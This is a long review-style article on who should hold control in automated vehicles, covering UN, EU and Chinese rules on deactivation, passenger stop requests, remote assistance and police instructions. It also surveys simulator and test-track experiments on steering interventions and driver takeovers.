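In May 2026, a month before the vote, the drafters listed ADS deactivation among the provisions that needed amendment or improvement, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The October 2026 proposal would only add a duty to respond to a user's request, not to obey it at once, so the ADS could respond by announcing that it will hand over after the next junction.

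A guidance document explaining the regulations may be adopted in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). It can't create new obligations, so a new limit on how long an ADS may delay would require an amendment to the regulations themselves.

In a vehicle without a steering wheel or pedals, nobody aboard can override the ADS by steering or braking. Regulators have adapted many older rules to such vehicles. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports 93 proposed amendments to existing UN regulations, and S&P Global's *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated driving systems* notes that the package covers vehicles without traditional driver controls. In the United States, NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Modernization of FMVSS No. 102* proposes an exception for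 vehicles without these controls in a standard on gear selection. Removing the controls prevents accidental overrides and misuse of the wheel, but it leaves passengers with only the inputs the manufacturer provides, such as a stop button.

### European and Chinese rules

The European Union has had its own rules for driverless vehicles since *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). At first, manufacturers could register no more than 1,500 vehicles of each type a year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481*, adopted on 3 March 2026, lifts that limit for automated valet parking, in which a car drives itself to and from a parking space at no more than 30 km/h.

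In normal operation, people can switch the parking function on or off only in a parking space or a designated handover area. Once someone starts to deactivate it, the function stays active until deactivation is complete or the car has reached a minimal risk condition, so that there is no period in which neither a person nor the function is driving.

The European Commission also requires tests of override or deactivation while the car is moving, both from outside and from inside. In the inside test, someone uses the driving controls, and the driving must then continue "according to the declared strategy of the manufacturer". When a passenger turns the wheel, one manufacturer's car might stop while another's might hand over the driving, and the passenger has no obvious way of knowing which to expect.

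A manufacturer that allows people to stay in the car while it parks must take measures against foreseeable misuse. Otherwise, the function may operate only when no person or animal is inside. When the car detects misuse, it must immediately go to a minimal risk condition. A passenger who plays with the controls can therefore stop the car, even if they can't steer it.

Stopping when a passenger tugs at the wheel is sensible in a car park. From 30 km/h, a car braking at 8 m/s² stops in about 4 m, and the traffic behind is slow. The same rule would be much harder to defend on a motorway, where any passenger could stop the vehicle among lorries.

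China published its mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, GB 44721:2026, on 30 July 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types from July 2028. If the fallback user of a Level 3 system doesn't take over, the vehicle must perform a minimum risk manoeuvre, preferably stopping at the roadside. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the manoeuvre must not prevent the fallback user from intervening. A driver who wakes up halfway through can therefore still take the wheel, which is consistent with SAE's reasoning about Level 3. But someone who has just woken up may steer badly, and taking the wheel would end a manoeuvre that the ADS was already carrying out.

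### A passenger's request to stop

SAE suggests that passengers in a vehicle without driving controls might demand a stop by pulling an emergency lever. The ADS would then drive to a safe place, such as an adjacent hard shoulder, or stop in its path. This is a mediated input because the passenger decides that the vehicle will stop, but the ADS determines where.

The case for filtering such requests is that many will be mistakes. A nervous passenger may press the button because a lorry is close, and a child may press it for fun. If the vehicle then stops in a fast lane, it needlessly endangers the people inside and the traffic behind.

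The argument for always letting passengers stop the vehicle is that they know things the ADS may have no sensor for, such as that one of them is having a heart attack or that someone outside has a coat caught in the door. The ADS may also be faulty, in which case it cannot be relied on to decide whether to stop.

Much of this disagreement disappears if the ADS always accepts the request but chooses the place. Call the share of requests that come from real emergencies g, the harm done by each second of delay in an emergency h, the extra time needed to reach a safe place T, and the expected harm from stopping in the lane s. If stopping in the safe place does no harm, the vehicle should stop in its lane only when

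g × h × T > s

The table uses made-up figures, with h set at 1 unit per second.

| Situation | Real emergencies (g) | Extra time (T) | Harm from delay (g × h × T) | Harm from stopping in lane (s) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway, hard shoulder nearby | 10% | 20 s | 2 | 5 | Drive to the shoulder |
| Long motorway bridge without a shoulder | 10% | 120 s | 12 | 5 | Stop in lane |
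| Quiet street | 10% | 20 s | 2 | 0.5 | Stop in lane |
| Motorway, hard shoulder nearby, button pressed again | 50% | 20 s | 10 | 5 | Stop in lane |

Nine out of ten passengers in the first three rows have no emergency, yet ignoring them is never the best response. Ignoring a real emergency could lead to a death, while a needless stop in a safe place mainly causes delay.

In the last row, a second press counts as further evidence, much as pushing through a stiff steering wheel does under soft protection. It may be weaker evidence here because people in a panic press buttons repeatedly, so the true share of emergencies could be well below 50%. Operators could estimate this share by recording why passengers asked to stop.

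The formula also depends on a working ADS. SAE's emergency lever sends a request to the ADS, so it may do nothing if the ADS has failed without detecting the failure. A separate circuit that applied the brakes directly would still work, but it would stop the vehicle wherever it was, perhaps on a level crossing. Such a circuit is therefore easiest to justify as a second stage, for passengers whose first request has had no effect.

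### Remote staff who advise and remote staff who drive

SAE distinguishes remote assistants, who help a driverless vehicle that continues to drive itself, from remote drivers, who operate it from a distance. For example, a vehicle with nobody in the driving seat might reach a crash scene where emergency crews are redirecting traffic. It signals for help, and a remote driver drives it through. A system that relies on a remote driver in this way, even occasionally, counts as Level 3.

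A remote assistant may instead propose a path, which the vehicle checks before following. This is a mediated override. The check is useful because the assistant's picture may be out of date. If it is half a second old, a vehicle moving at 30 km/h has travelled another 4 m, and a pedestrian may have stepped out. The check also limits the damage a careless assistant or an attacker on the data link could do.

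A vehicle often needs help because it has misunderstood the scene. Suppose it has classified a plastic sheet on the road as a solid obstacle. The assistant recognises the sheet and proposes a path over it. If the check on that path relies on the same classification, it will reject the path and the vehicle will stay put. The assistant therefore has to be able to correct some of the vehicle's conclusions, such as what a stationary object is or whether a lane is closed. But the assistant could also be wrong, for example if the sheet covers a hole.

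A vehicle waiting for help is usually stationary or slow, so rejecting a good path tends to cause a delay, while accepting a bad one could injure someone. This favours a strict check in most cases. The case for strictness is weaker if the vehicle is blocking an ambulance or standing on a railway line, because delay can then be dangerous too.

In May 2026 the UN drafters listed remote assistance among the topics that the original versions of the two regulations did not address, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The US consumer organisation Consumer Reports (2026) asked NHTSA to require crash reports to state whether the operator had used remote assistance or remote operation. It also asked for figures on the distance driven, because crash counts are hard to interpret without them. To evaluate the vehicle's check on proposed paths, regulators would also need to know how often vehicles reject a path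 and how often the assistant turns out to have been right.

### Instructions from police and other road-safety agents

Police officers and others who direct traffic can give orders to any driver, so an ADS needs a way to obey them. Draft UN guidance proposed by the United Kingdom and summarised by GlobalAutoRegs lists typical instructions, such as pulling over, giving way, moving out of the way, avoiding a certain road and not overtaking. An officer might give these instructions with lights, sirens, loudspeakers, written signs or messages on a light bar.

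The ADS must have strategies for detecting and responding to these instructions, but it needn't carry them out alone. It may hand over to the fallback user, if there is one. The manufacturer may also rely on remote staff or let the officer drive the vehicle. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a further proposal to confirm that switching off the ADS is an appropriate response if doing so allows one of these other methods to work.

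These alternatives are too slow for some instructions. Remote staff have to notice the request and understand the scene, and an officer can't get into a moving car. If an officer steps into the road with a raised hand, the ADS has to stop by itself. Handing over control makes more sense when the vehicle is stationary and the officer wants it moved, though the officer can drive it only if it has manual controls.

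Obeying an officer may also mean breaking a traffic rule, for instance by driving through a red light. The ADS therefore has to determine whether the person waving is really an officer. A robber could stop a robotaxi with a store-bought flashing light or a handwritten sign. But an ADS that required proof might fail to obey a real officer in an emergency.

The harm from obeying an impostor depends on the instruction. A needless stop is usually a nuisance, but it could be much worse if someone wants to rob the passenger. Letting a stranger drive the vehicle away is worse in almost every case. An ADS could reasonably stop first and have remote staff verify the officer before it moves off or unlocks the controls.

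The draft global regulation required a vehicle to remain stationary after a collision "unless directed by a road safety agent", according to the carmakers' association Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026). The association objected that emergency response times vary widely across the United States and that an agent may not be nearby. Passengers could be stuck in a live traffic lane at night. But moving even a metre could kill someone lying underneath the vehicle, and the vehicle may be unable to tell whether anyone is there. A remote assistant who could speak to witnesses might resolve some of these cases before the police arrived.

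An ADS may also fail to recognise that it is receiving an instruction. For example, police cars sometimes hold back traffic by driving slowly across all the lanes of a motorway. An ADS that classified them only as slow vehicles could treat driving around them as ordinary overtaking, without applying its filter on police instructions.

An officer at the roadside can't correct such an error in every car, but the state could by withdrawing permission for the whole fleet. Consumer Reports wants state and local officials to keep their powers over automated vehicles, partly because these officials oversee how the vehicles deal with first responders.

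## Experiments: the automation intervenes while a person drives

Researchers can stage conflicts between driver and automation in a simulator or on a test track to test whether mistaken drivers yield when the steering wheel resists them, and what happens when hard protection blocks steering that a driver needs. Laboratories at the University of Michigan, the German Aerospace Center (DLR) and the University of Tsukuba have done much of this work for steering.

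### Five driving modes

Bhardwaj, Ghasemi and colleagues (2020), in *Who's the Boss?*, had 11 people steer a simulated military vehicle at 36 km/h along an 850 m course with ten obstacles on its centreline. The simple simulator had one monitor and a motorised steering wheel. Each obstacle came into view 40 m ahead, which left about four seconds to avoid it. On every run, the driver could not see two of the obstacles (human faults), the automation failed to detect another two (automation faults), and both could detect the other six. The drivers knew these numbers, but not where the faults would occur.

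In the two baseline modes, either the driver or the automation steered alone. The other three modes combined the two. With "Autopilot", the automation steered until the driver pressed a button to switch it off. With "Active Safety", the driver steered until the automation predicted a collision, and a stiff motor then turned the wheel in the driver's hands. With haptic shared control, the driver could overpower the motor.

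| Mode | No fault | Human fault | Automation fault | All obstacles hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 0 of 264 | 66 of 66 | – | 20% |
| Automation alone | 0 of 24 | – | 6 of 6 | 20% |
| Active Safety | 3 of 198 | 19 of 66 | 0 of 66 | 6.7% |
| Autopilot | 5 of 198 | 4 of 66 | 1 of 66 | 3.0% |
| Haptic shared control | 1 of 198 | 3 of 66 | 2 of 66 | 1.8% |

All three combinations prevented most of the collisions that one side alone would have had, but under Active Safety and Autopilot, the side that wasn't already steering was slow to correct the side that was. Active Safety handled human faults badly. When the wheel began to turn for no reason the drivers could see, they often refused to let go, and they hit 29% of the invisible obstacles. With Autopilot, the automation was already steering, so they let it carry on. Autopilot's weakness was automation faults. Drivers hit only one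 obstacle in those cases, but they noticed late and swerved wide. On average, the car was 8.3 m from the obstacle when it had moved a metre off the centreline, compared with 11 m under Active Safety.

Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that haptic shared control gave the best overall performance. The collision counts support this only weakly, because the difference between its 6 collisions and Autopilot's 10 could easily be chance. The only significant difference between the three modes was Active Safety's poor record on human faults. Better evidence is that drivers avoided obstacles more neatly with haptic shared control, straying 2.48 m from the centreline on average, compared with 2.63 m under Autopilot and 2.74 m under Active Safety.

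Sharing the wheel also caused new collisions. In the three combined modes, drivers hit 9 of the 594 obstacles that both the driver and the automation could detect, although neither hit any of these when steering alone. These collisions matter more when faults are rarer than in the experiment. If the driver and the automation each missed only one obstacle in 1,000, then at the measured rates a person alone would hit 0.1% of obstacles, and a person with haptic shared control about 0.5%. Sharing would help only if the driver missed more than about one obstacle in 185. That threshold depends on a single collision in 198, so it could be far off. Still, when the driver and the automation both rarely make mistakes, sharing prevents few collisions and can cause more than it prevents.

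### Stiff, soft or decoupled steering

Active Safety failed partly because the motor and the driver were turning the same wheel. A steer-by-wire car could swerve without the driver's cooperation. *The Effects of Driver Coupling and Automation Impedance on Emergency Steering Interventions* (Bhardwaj, Lu and colleagues, 2020) tested the benefits and drawbacks of doing so. Forty-eight drivers aged 20 to 30, in three groups of 16, each drove a simulated saloon at a constant 60 km/h. Occasionally a pedestrian, a deer or another vehicle entered the lane from the right, leaving about one second to avoid it, and the automation swerved to the left.

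For one group, the driver's steering had no effect during the swerve, though the driver could still feel the motor through the wheel. The other two groups could still steer, with a motor stiffness of 18.5 N·m/rad for one group and 6.0 N·m/rad for the other. The automation worked correctly for the first eight obstacles, then failed without warning on the last drive. For half of each group, it did not react to an obstacle, and for the other half, it swerved into oncoming traffic when there was no obstacle.

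| Collisions when the automation | Decoupled | Coupled, stiff | Coupled, soft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swerved correctly | 0 of 128 | 6 of 128 | 29 of 128 |
| Ignored an obstacle | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Swerved into oncoming traffic | 8 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

The drivers with the stiff motor said they recognised the false swerve but couldn't overpower it in time. Their protection was nominally soft, but in practice it was almost as hard as decoupling. At a disagreement of 30°, the stiff motor pushed back with 9.7 N·m, which corresponds to a force close to the 50 N at the rim that UN Regulation 79 allows for lane keeping functions. A driver can overcome such a force, but may not manage it within a second when startled.

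The soft motor may not have helped much even when it was right. Drivers hit 23% of obstacles with the soft motor and 25% when the automation did nothing, although the second figure comes from only eight drivers. No group drove without automation throughout, so the experiment can't show how much the soft motor helped.

De Winter's estimate in the debate on shared control used the first and last rows of this table and assumed that 1% of swerves were false. If that share is w instead, the expected collision rates are

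decoupled: w

coupled, stiff: 0.047 × (1 − w) + 0.875 × w

coupled, soft: 0.227 × (1 − w) + 0.375 × w

Decoupling has the lowest rate until w reaches about 27%, and soft coupling has the lowest rate above that. The stiff motor never has the lowest rate, although it looks like a compromise. For a swerving function, w could easily exceed 27% even with good sensors, because false alarms may outnumber real emergencies. However, every false swerve in the experiment met oncoming traffic, while on a real road the next lane would often be empty.

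Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest making the motor stiff when the automation is confident and soft when it isn't. This would help with doubtful detections, but a driver would still face the stiff motor whenever the automation was confident but wrong.

They had also expected decoupled drivers to take longer to resume control afterwards, and found no significant difference.

### Drivers who resist the wheel

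In *Interaction design for automation initiated steering manoeuvres for collision avoidance*, Hesse, Schieben and colleagues looked for a design that would make the car swerve effectively and still let drivers stop a false swerve. They ran three experiments at DLR, each with different drivers and building on the one before. In all three, the obstacle appeared too late for braking alone to prevent a collision. They counted a false swerve as controlled if the car strayed no more than 0.85 m from its path.

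| Experiment | Steering intervention | Collisions in a real emergency | False swerves controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator, 100 km/h | None | 10 of 10 | – |
| Simulator, 100 km/h | Coupled, up to 9.9 N·m | 18 of 30 | 10 of 30 |
| Test track, 50 km/h | None | 15 of 15 | – |
| Test track, 50 km/h | Coupled | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Test track, 50 km/h | Decoupled for at least 0.5 s | 1 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
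| Simulator, 100 km/h | None | 15 of 15 | – |
| Simulator, 100 km/h | Decoupled until the driver countersteered by 22° | 5 of 42 | 0 of 42 |

In the first experiment, a strong motor on a normal steering wheel prevented 12 of 30 collisions. Some of the others happened because drivers countersteered or held the wheel tightly. Yet the motor was already too strong for most drivers in a false alarm. Six of the ten drivers warned beforehand by two short tugs to the left controlled the false swerve, compared with one of the ten warned by a beep.

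In the second experiment, DLR used a Volkswagen Passat with steer-by-wire and told the drivers that they were testing the steering system. With the wheel coupled, the intervention moved the car only 45 cm sideways, compared with 36 cm for drivers without help. Drivers could easily control the intervention in a false alarm, but it was useless when there was a real obstacle. With the wheel decoupled, the car avoided the obstacle in 14 of 15 cases. In a false alarm, however, it ended up 1.8 m to the side on average, even though Hesse and colleagues had reduced the speed to 30 km/h for safety. *Interaction design of automatic steering for collision avoidance* (Heesen, Dziennus and colleagues, 2014) describes the same 45 drivers, so it isn't a separate confirmation.

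The track drivers had countersteered by less than 22° against a justified swerve and by more against a false one. In the third experiment, Hesse and colleagues therefore gave the steering back as soon as the driver passed 22°. This is a delayed override that treats strong countersteering as a sign that the driver really means to override. In the false alarms, every driver passed the threshold, but only after about 0.7 s, and the car strayed 1.7 to 2.0 m. At 100 km/h, the car would have strayed more than 0.85 m even if the driver had reacted in 0.5 s.

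So reading the driver's intention more accurately wouldn't have been enough. A swerve has to be fast to work, and by the time a driver recognises it as a mistake, the car may already be in the next lane. Hesse and colleagues doubt that drivers can control a false swerve in such emergencies at all. An earlier warning might help, but they couldn't test one because it would have given the drivers time to avoid the obstacle themselves.

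Much of the resistance seems to be a reflex. Fricke, Griesche and colleagues (2015), in *Driver behavior following an automatic steering intervention*, confronted 40 drivers in a simulator with a collision they couldn't avoid. When the automation steered, most of them gripped the wheel hard or countersteered. Asked afterwards, most hadn't realised that the system had intervened. Someone who doesn't know that the automation is steering can't be objecting to its decision. This weakens one argument for soft protection, that a driver who pushes through the extra force has shown what they want.

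In a second drive, Fricke and colleagues told the drivers to hold the wheel loosely, and significantly more of them did. The drivers had already been through the emergency once, so experience may explain some of the change. The finding also seems hard for a carmaker to use, since nobody should drive with a loose grip all the time and an instruction in the last second would come too late.

About half of the drivers in the first drive also braked, according to Fricke and colleagues. Hesse and colleagues leave open what an evasive steering function should do then. It could stop the swerve when the driver brakes, or ignore the brake pedal until the swerve is over. Stopping would cancel many good swerves, because most people brake in an emergency anyway. Ignoring the pedal would suppress the driver's braking as well as their steering.

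### Warnings, soft protection and hard protection

In the DLR experiments, the automation started a manoeuvre, whereas the Tsukuba group has mostly studied automation that stops one, usually a lane change towards a vehicle the driver hasn't noticed.

*Support by Warning or by Action* (Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai, 2007), an early simulator experiment, compared an audible warning, an automatic safety action and no support. Both kinds of support prevented accidents, and drivers accepted the automatic action as long as it couldn't surprise them. *Design of a Steering Protection System for Collision Avoidance in Lane-change* (Itoh and Inagaki, 2012) then compared a warning, a stiffer wheel (soft protection) and full cancellation of the driver's steering (hard protection) when a vehicle was in the blind spot. Hard protection prevented more collisions than soft protection, and drivers found it as acceptable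 as the other two. However, Inagaki reports that drivers sometimes prefer soft protection even though it protects them less well.

All this assumed that the system could detect the hazards. *Design and Evaluation of Semi-automated Steering Interventions for Avoiding Collisions*, a doctoral thesis by Alzamili (2020), who also publishes as Husam Muslim, also included hazards that it couldn't detect. The 48 participants drove a Honda simulator at 80 km/h and had to overtake slower cars. In response to a dangerous lane change, the system raised the torque needed to turn the wheel from 1 to 9.6 N·m for half of them. On the simulator's 38 cm wheel, that is about 50 N at the rim, again the limit in Regulation 79. For the other half, the system disconnected the steering wheel and kept the car in its lane, while the driver still controlled the speed.

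| Collisions | Soft protection | Hard protection |
|---|---|---|
| Detectable hazard, side collision | 6 of 48 | 0 of 48 |
| Detectable hazard, rear-end collision | 1 of 48 | 3 of 48 |
| Undetectable hazard, side collision | 23 of 48 | 20 of 48 |
| Undetectable hazard, rear-end collision | 9 of 48 | 20 of 48 |

Hard protection did better against the hazards it was designed for and worse against the others. In one scenario, the system stopped a lane change because of a motorcycle in the blind spot. The car ahead then stopped suddenly, which the system couldn't detect, and braking alone was almost never enough. Drivers with soft protection could still steer, but those with hard protection had to wait until three seconds after the system announced that the first danger had passed. At 80 km/h, the car travels 67 m in those three seconds. Drivers with hard protection also braked later, perhaps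 because a wheel that no longer steered the car distracted them.

Across all four rows, soft protection had 39 collisions and hard protection had 43. The totals are close because Alzamili made half of the hazards undetectable. At the same collision rates, hard protection would have fewer collisions than soft protection if less than a third of hazards were undetectable, and more if the share were higher. Drivers preferred hard protection when the system could detect the hazard and soft protection when it couldn't.

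*Design and Evaluation of Adaptive Collision Avoidance Systems*, by Muslim and Itoh, combines the two forms of protection to use each where it works best. The adaptive system uses soft protection, which stiffens the wheel, when the driver could see the other vehicle, and hard protection, which takes over the steering, when that vehicle is in the blind spot. Muslim and Itoh tested it on 40 drivers in four groups of ten, and each driver met four hazards, all detectable. Drivers without help had 27 collisions in 40 dangerous lane changes, compared with 10 for those with soft protection, 5 for those with the adaptive system and none for those with hard protection. Yet drivers trusted the adaptive system more than hard protection, so choosing between the two by trust would have meant more collisions.

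The adaptive system still failed some drivers because they overpowered the stiff wheel. Muslim and Itoh (2021), in *Long-Term Evaluation of Drivers' Behavioral Adaptation to an Adaptive Collision Avoidance System*, followed 42 people through four weekly sessions. They drove the first without help and used the system in the second after reading a two-page description. Before the third and fourth, they had half an hour of training.

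| Position of the other vehicle | System's response | Week 1, no help | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partly visible through the front window | Stiffer wheel | 8 of 42 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Partly visible in the mirror | Stiffer wheel | 13 of 42 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Blind spot | Automatic steering | 35 of 42 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Approaching fast from behind | Stiffer wheel and slowing | 21 of 42 | 16 | 7 | 0 |

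A stiff steering wheel was enough when drivers had overlooked a vehicle beside them. It helped much less at first when a car was approaching quickly from behind. Drivers could see that car but misjudged its speed, so a second look in the mirror might only have confirmed their mistake. Soft protection seems to work better when drivers haven't noticed a hazard than when they have noticed it but misjudged it.

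Training may not explain all of the fall to zero collisions, because all the drivers went through the sessions in the same order and got repeated practice on the same four hazards. Muslim and Itoh still counted 21 near-crashes in the last week. The drivers couldn't see or feel a collision, so someone who overpowered the wheel and hit the fast car got no feedback from the crash itself. Trust rose in the third week and slipped a little in the fourth, while the drivers' understanding of the system kept improving. Muslim and Itoh interpret this as trust settling at a more appropriate level.

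### Rare emergencies in a short session

In Alzamili's first experiment, four of each driver's 24 lane changes were dangerous, which is likely a far larger share than on a real road. People who meet a hazard every few minutes are probably more alert than ordinary drivers, and they soon learn how the intervention feels. A driver whose car intervenes once in five years will react each time as drivers did on their first drive in the study by Fricke and colleagues.

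Surprise is hard to study because each person can be surprised only once, so Bhardwaj and colleagues had just eight false swerves in each group. Three collisions in eight are compatible with a true collision rate between about 9% and 76%. Even the Tsukuba result for hard protection, no collisions in 40, is compatible with a true rate of up to 7%.

False alarms are a bigger gap in these experiments. The Tsukuba researchers didn't stage any lane changes that the system blocked by mistake, and in the other experiments the researchers set the number of false swerves. The choice between soft and hard protection depends both on how people react once a conflict has begun and on how often the automation would start one for no reason, and such experiments can measure only the first.

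The set-ups also favoured steering intervention. In both Michigan experiments the speed was fixed, so neither the driver nor the automation could brake. The simulator at Tsukuba hid the blind spot even from drivers who turned their heads. On a real road, some drivers would have slowed down or glanced over their shoulder, and hard protection would have helped less.

Counting collisions also treats them all as equally bad. Hitting a stationary car at 60 km/h and hitting an oncoming one at the same speed each count as one collision, although the second releases far more energy. A design that prevents several rear-end collisions but causes one head-on collision could look safe in these tables and still kill more people.

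Even Muslim and Itoh's month-long experiment could hardly have detected whether such protection makes drivers less watchful, because its drivers spent only a few hours in the simulator, met hazards every week and received training in between.

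## Experiments: a person interrupts the automation

When the automation is driving, an immediate override lets the person stop it from making a mistake, but also lets them interrupt a manoeuvre that would have prevented a crash. The harm depends on how many drivers interrupt a correct manoeuvre and how well they drive afterwards.

### A box on a test track

Britten and Hankey (2023), in *Human Factors of Driving Automation*, studied such interruptions in a real car at Virginia Tech. Thirty-six people aged 30 to 75 sat at the wheel of a Ford Edge that appeared to drive itself, while a researcher in the back seat actually steered it with a second set of controls. The participants knew that someone in the back had controls, but Britten and Hankey had told them this person was a backup for the automation.

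The participants first spent about two hours on public roads, mostly in a mode that let them take their eyes off the road. On the test track, their car then followed two seconds behind another car at 72 km/h, which blocked their view of a cardboard box in the lane. For half of the participants, the front car swerved around the box and the test car braked. For the other half, the front car braked and the test car swerved. The researcher aimed for an acceleration of about 3 m/s² in both manoeuvres, far below the tyres' limit, and no participant needed to intervene.

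The cameras produced usable video of 34 participants. Eleven reached for the steering wheel or the brake pedal, and two interrupted the manoeuvre, one while the car was braking and one while it was swerving. Both pressed the brake pedal, which switched the automation off. Nobody used the cancel button, probably because the briefing had emphasised the pedal.

The journal article on the same study, *Do you trust me?* (2023), describes the two interruptions. The first driver pressed the brake 3.0 s after the car began to brake, steered around the box into the next lane and stopped. The second pressed it 2.3 s into the swerve, when the car was already moving into the next lane, and also stopped safely. Both had been watching the road when the manoeuvre began, as had 20 others, who let the car continue.

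Britten and Hankey conclude that about 3 m/s² is appropriate for such manoeuvres because it doesn't lead to unsafe interventions, but two safe interventions are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 78%. The second intervention also raises a doubt about the method, because the driver didn't steer until the lane change was complete, yet the car followed the same path as in the uninterrupted runs. Software that switches off when the driver brakes couldn't keep steering during such a gap, as a researcher in the back seat can.

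### Drivers told to take over

Two simulator experiments at the Technical University of Berlin had much less reassuring results. In *What happens when drivers of automated vehicles take over control in critical brake situations?*, Roche, Thüring and Trukenbrod (2020) put 42 attentive drivers through nine emergencies in which a vehicle ahead braked. The drivers took over very quickly, but they braked much harder than the automation and changed lanes when they didn't need to. They could have skidded or hit a vehicle that was behind or overtaking them.

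Roche, Becker and Thüring (2022), in *What happens when drivers of automated vehicles take over control*, then studied steering in critical lane changes. Sixty drivers heard a signal to take over while the car was swerving around an obstacle and back. They again reacted quickly but steered and braked more than necessary, which made them more likely to leave the lane or crash.

The Virginia Tech participants could leave the car alone, whereas the Berlin drivers had to intervene. The two designs therefore measure different parts of the same risk:

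P(crash caused by an override) = P(driver interrupts) × P(crash | driver interrupts)

Britten and Hankey's experiment mainly estimates the first factor, and the Berlin experiments mainly provide evidence about the second. Multiplying the results would be a mistake because in Virginia only people who wanted to intervene did so, at a moment they chose, while in Berlin the researchers chose the moment and everyone took over, including people who would have let the car finish. An instruction to take over may also suggest that the automation is failing, which is a good reason to brake hard.

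Drivers who choose to intervene may be better prepared than average, or more frightened. In *Driver-initiated take-overs during critical braking maneuvers in automated driving* (Becker, Brandenburg and Thüring, 2022), 100 simulator drivers chose whether to take over during hard automatic braking. They were more likely to do so when they trusted the automation less and when the car ahead was closer. According to *Do you trust me?*, drivers took over in 15.7% to 25.5% of cases, and some of these interventions led to collisions. Drivers may therefore intervene most often when they have the least room for error.

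### Drivers who prefer a different manoeuvre

Some drivers interrupt because they disagree with the car's plan. *Designing Safe Transition Phases with Minimal Risk Maneuvers of Automated Vehicles* (Karakaya, 2024), a doctoral thesis at the Technical University of Munich, includes an experiment with 56 people in a moving simulator. The car drove itself at 80 km/h in the right lane of a three-lane motorway while they did a task on a tablet. A broken-down vehicle stood 200 m ahead. The car announced its manoeuvre, then stopped either in its lane or on the hard shoulder. Each person experienced both.

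Half of the drivers could override the car normally. For the other half, the pedals did nothing, but the steering wheel still worked if they overcame a strong counterforce.

| | Input allowed | Pedals blocked, wheel stiff |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers who intervened at least once | 20 of 28 | 16 of 28 |
| Interventions | 27 of 56 manoeuvres | 21 of 56 manoeuvres |
| Collisions | 1 | 3 |

The automation made no errors, so nobody would have crashed if they had left it in control. Nearly everyone who intervened steered left to overtake the broken-down vehicle, and the four who crashed hadn't reliably checked for traffic coming from behind. When Karakaya asked why they had intervened, disagreement with the car's choice of manoeuvre was the reason in two-thirds of the answers, and distrust of the automation came up in only 13%.

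The difference between one collision and three could easily be due to chance. Still, partial blocking is dangerous because a driver who forces the car into the next lane can then neither brake nor accelerate. Karakaya concludes that a car that blocks the driver's input must block the steering wheel and both pedals, which would require steer-by-wire.

A second experiment, with 36 drivers, tested whether better information could replace blocking. A head-up display marked the obstacle and the car's planned path, and one version also recommended an action to the driver. The recommendation didn't make drivers less likely to intervene, but when the middle lane was occupied, it reduced the share of interventions in which they moved into that lane from 70% to 21%. Telling drivers what they can safely do may therefore work better than telling them to do nothing.

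Drivers may also be right to avoid stopping in the lane. In another of Karakaya's experiments, 35 people drove behind or beside an automated car that met an obstacle. They coped best when the car stopped on the hard shoulder, less well when it swerved left, and worst when it stopped in its lane. The swerve simulated an intervention by the person in the automated car. An override can therefore help the traffic behind if the next lane is free.

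Karakaya therefore proposes that the driver's authority should depend on the traffic. If the lane to the left is free, the car gives the driver five seconds to take over and recommends passing on the left. If the driver doesn't respond, or if the lane is occupied from the start, the car blocks all input where possible and stops by itself. None of the four studies in the thesis tested this complete procedure. The procedure assumes that the car detects obstacles and traffic correctly, so it doesn't cover many of the cases in which a driver most needs to intervene. China's new standard would probably forbid it, because the standard doesn't allow a minimum risk manoeuvre to prevent the fallback user from intervening.

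The table compares the experiments.

| Experiment | Manoeuvre | Drivers' choice | Interruptions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britten and Hankey | Mild braking or swerve, test track | Free | 2 of 34 (6%) | No collisions |
| Becker, Brandenburg and Thüring | Hard braking, simulator | Free | 15.7–25.5% | Some collisions |
| Karakaya, first experiment | Stop in lane or on hard shoulder, simulator | Free, partly blocked for half | 48 of 112 (43%) | 4 collisions |
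| Roche, Thüring and Trukenbrod | Hard braking, simulator | Had to take over | – | Excessive braking, needless lane changes |
| Roche, Becker and Thüring | Swerve and return, simulator | Had to take over | – | Excessive steering and braking, higher risk of collision |

The gap between 6% and 43% has several possible causes. Karakaya's drivers were in a simulator, where a mistake can't hurt anyone, and they heard an announcement nine seconds before they would have reached the obstacle. Their average age was 26, compared with 54 in Virginia. Their car was also going to stop on a motorway, which many drivers consider wrong, whereas avoiding a box is uncontroversial.

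### Gradual and sudden handover

If drivers overreact when they suddenly have full control, the car could return control gradually. *Transitions Between Highly Automated and Longitudinally Assisted Driving* (Maggi, Romano and Carsten, 2020) compared sudden and gradual handovers of the steering in a simulator at the University of Leeds, with cruise control managing the speed throughout. Each of the 16 drivers made 12 transitions. In some, the car asked them to take over, and in others they took over unprompted after completing a set number of searches in a visual task on a laptop.

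In the immediate handover, the car stopped steering as soon as the driver held the wheel and pressed a button. In two of the three gradual versions, it kept pulling firmly towards the centre of the lane for 2, 7 or 15 seconds. In the third, it helped only if it was about to leave the lane. Drivers then had to change lanes, sometimes with a vehicle in the blind spot. Two of the gradual versions resisted steering towards that vehicle.

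Drivers who started the transition themselves took 9.5 s on average to request control, compared with 5.0 s for drivers who responded to a request from the car. They also put 46% more effort into steering against firm guidance than the other drivers did, but there was no significant difference with weak or no guidance. Maggi and colleagues therefore recommend firm guidance only when the car starts the handover.

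Even when the car had asked for the takeover, half of the participants wandered more within the lane after firm guidance ended abruptly. Maggi and colleagues suggest that these drivers had thought the car was still in charge. On average, drivers believed they had most of the authority whichever version they were using, so designers can't rely on them to notice how much control they have.

Maggi and colleagues conclude that gradual handovers improved driving overall. Drivers crashed half as often in the lane change when they had spent 15 seconds in the preceding phase rather than 2. This supports the conclusion less well than it seems to, because the comparison includes the immediate handover, in which drivers steered for those 15 seconds without help. The result shows the value of having time at the wheel before a difficult manoeuvre, which a driver who overrides to avoid something doesn't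 have.

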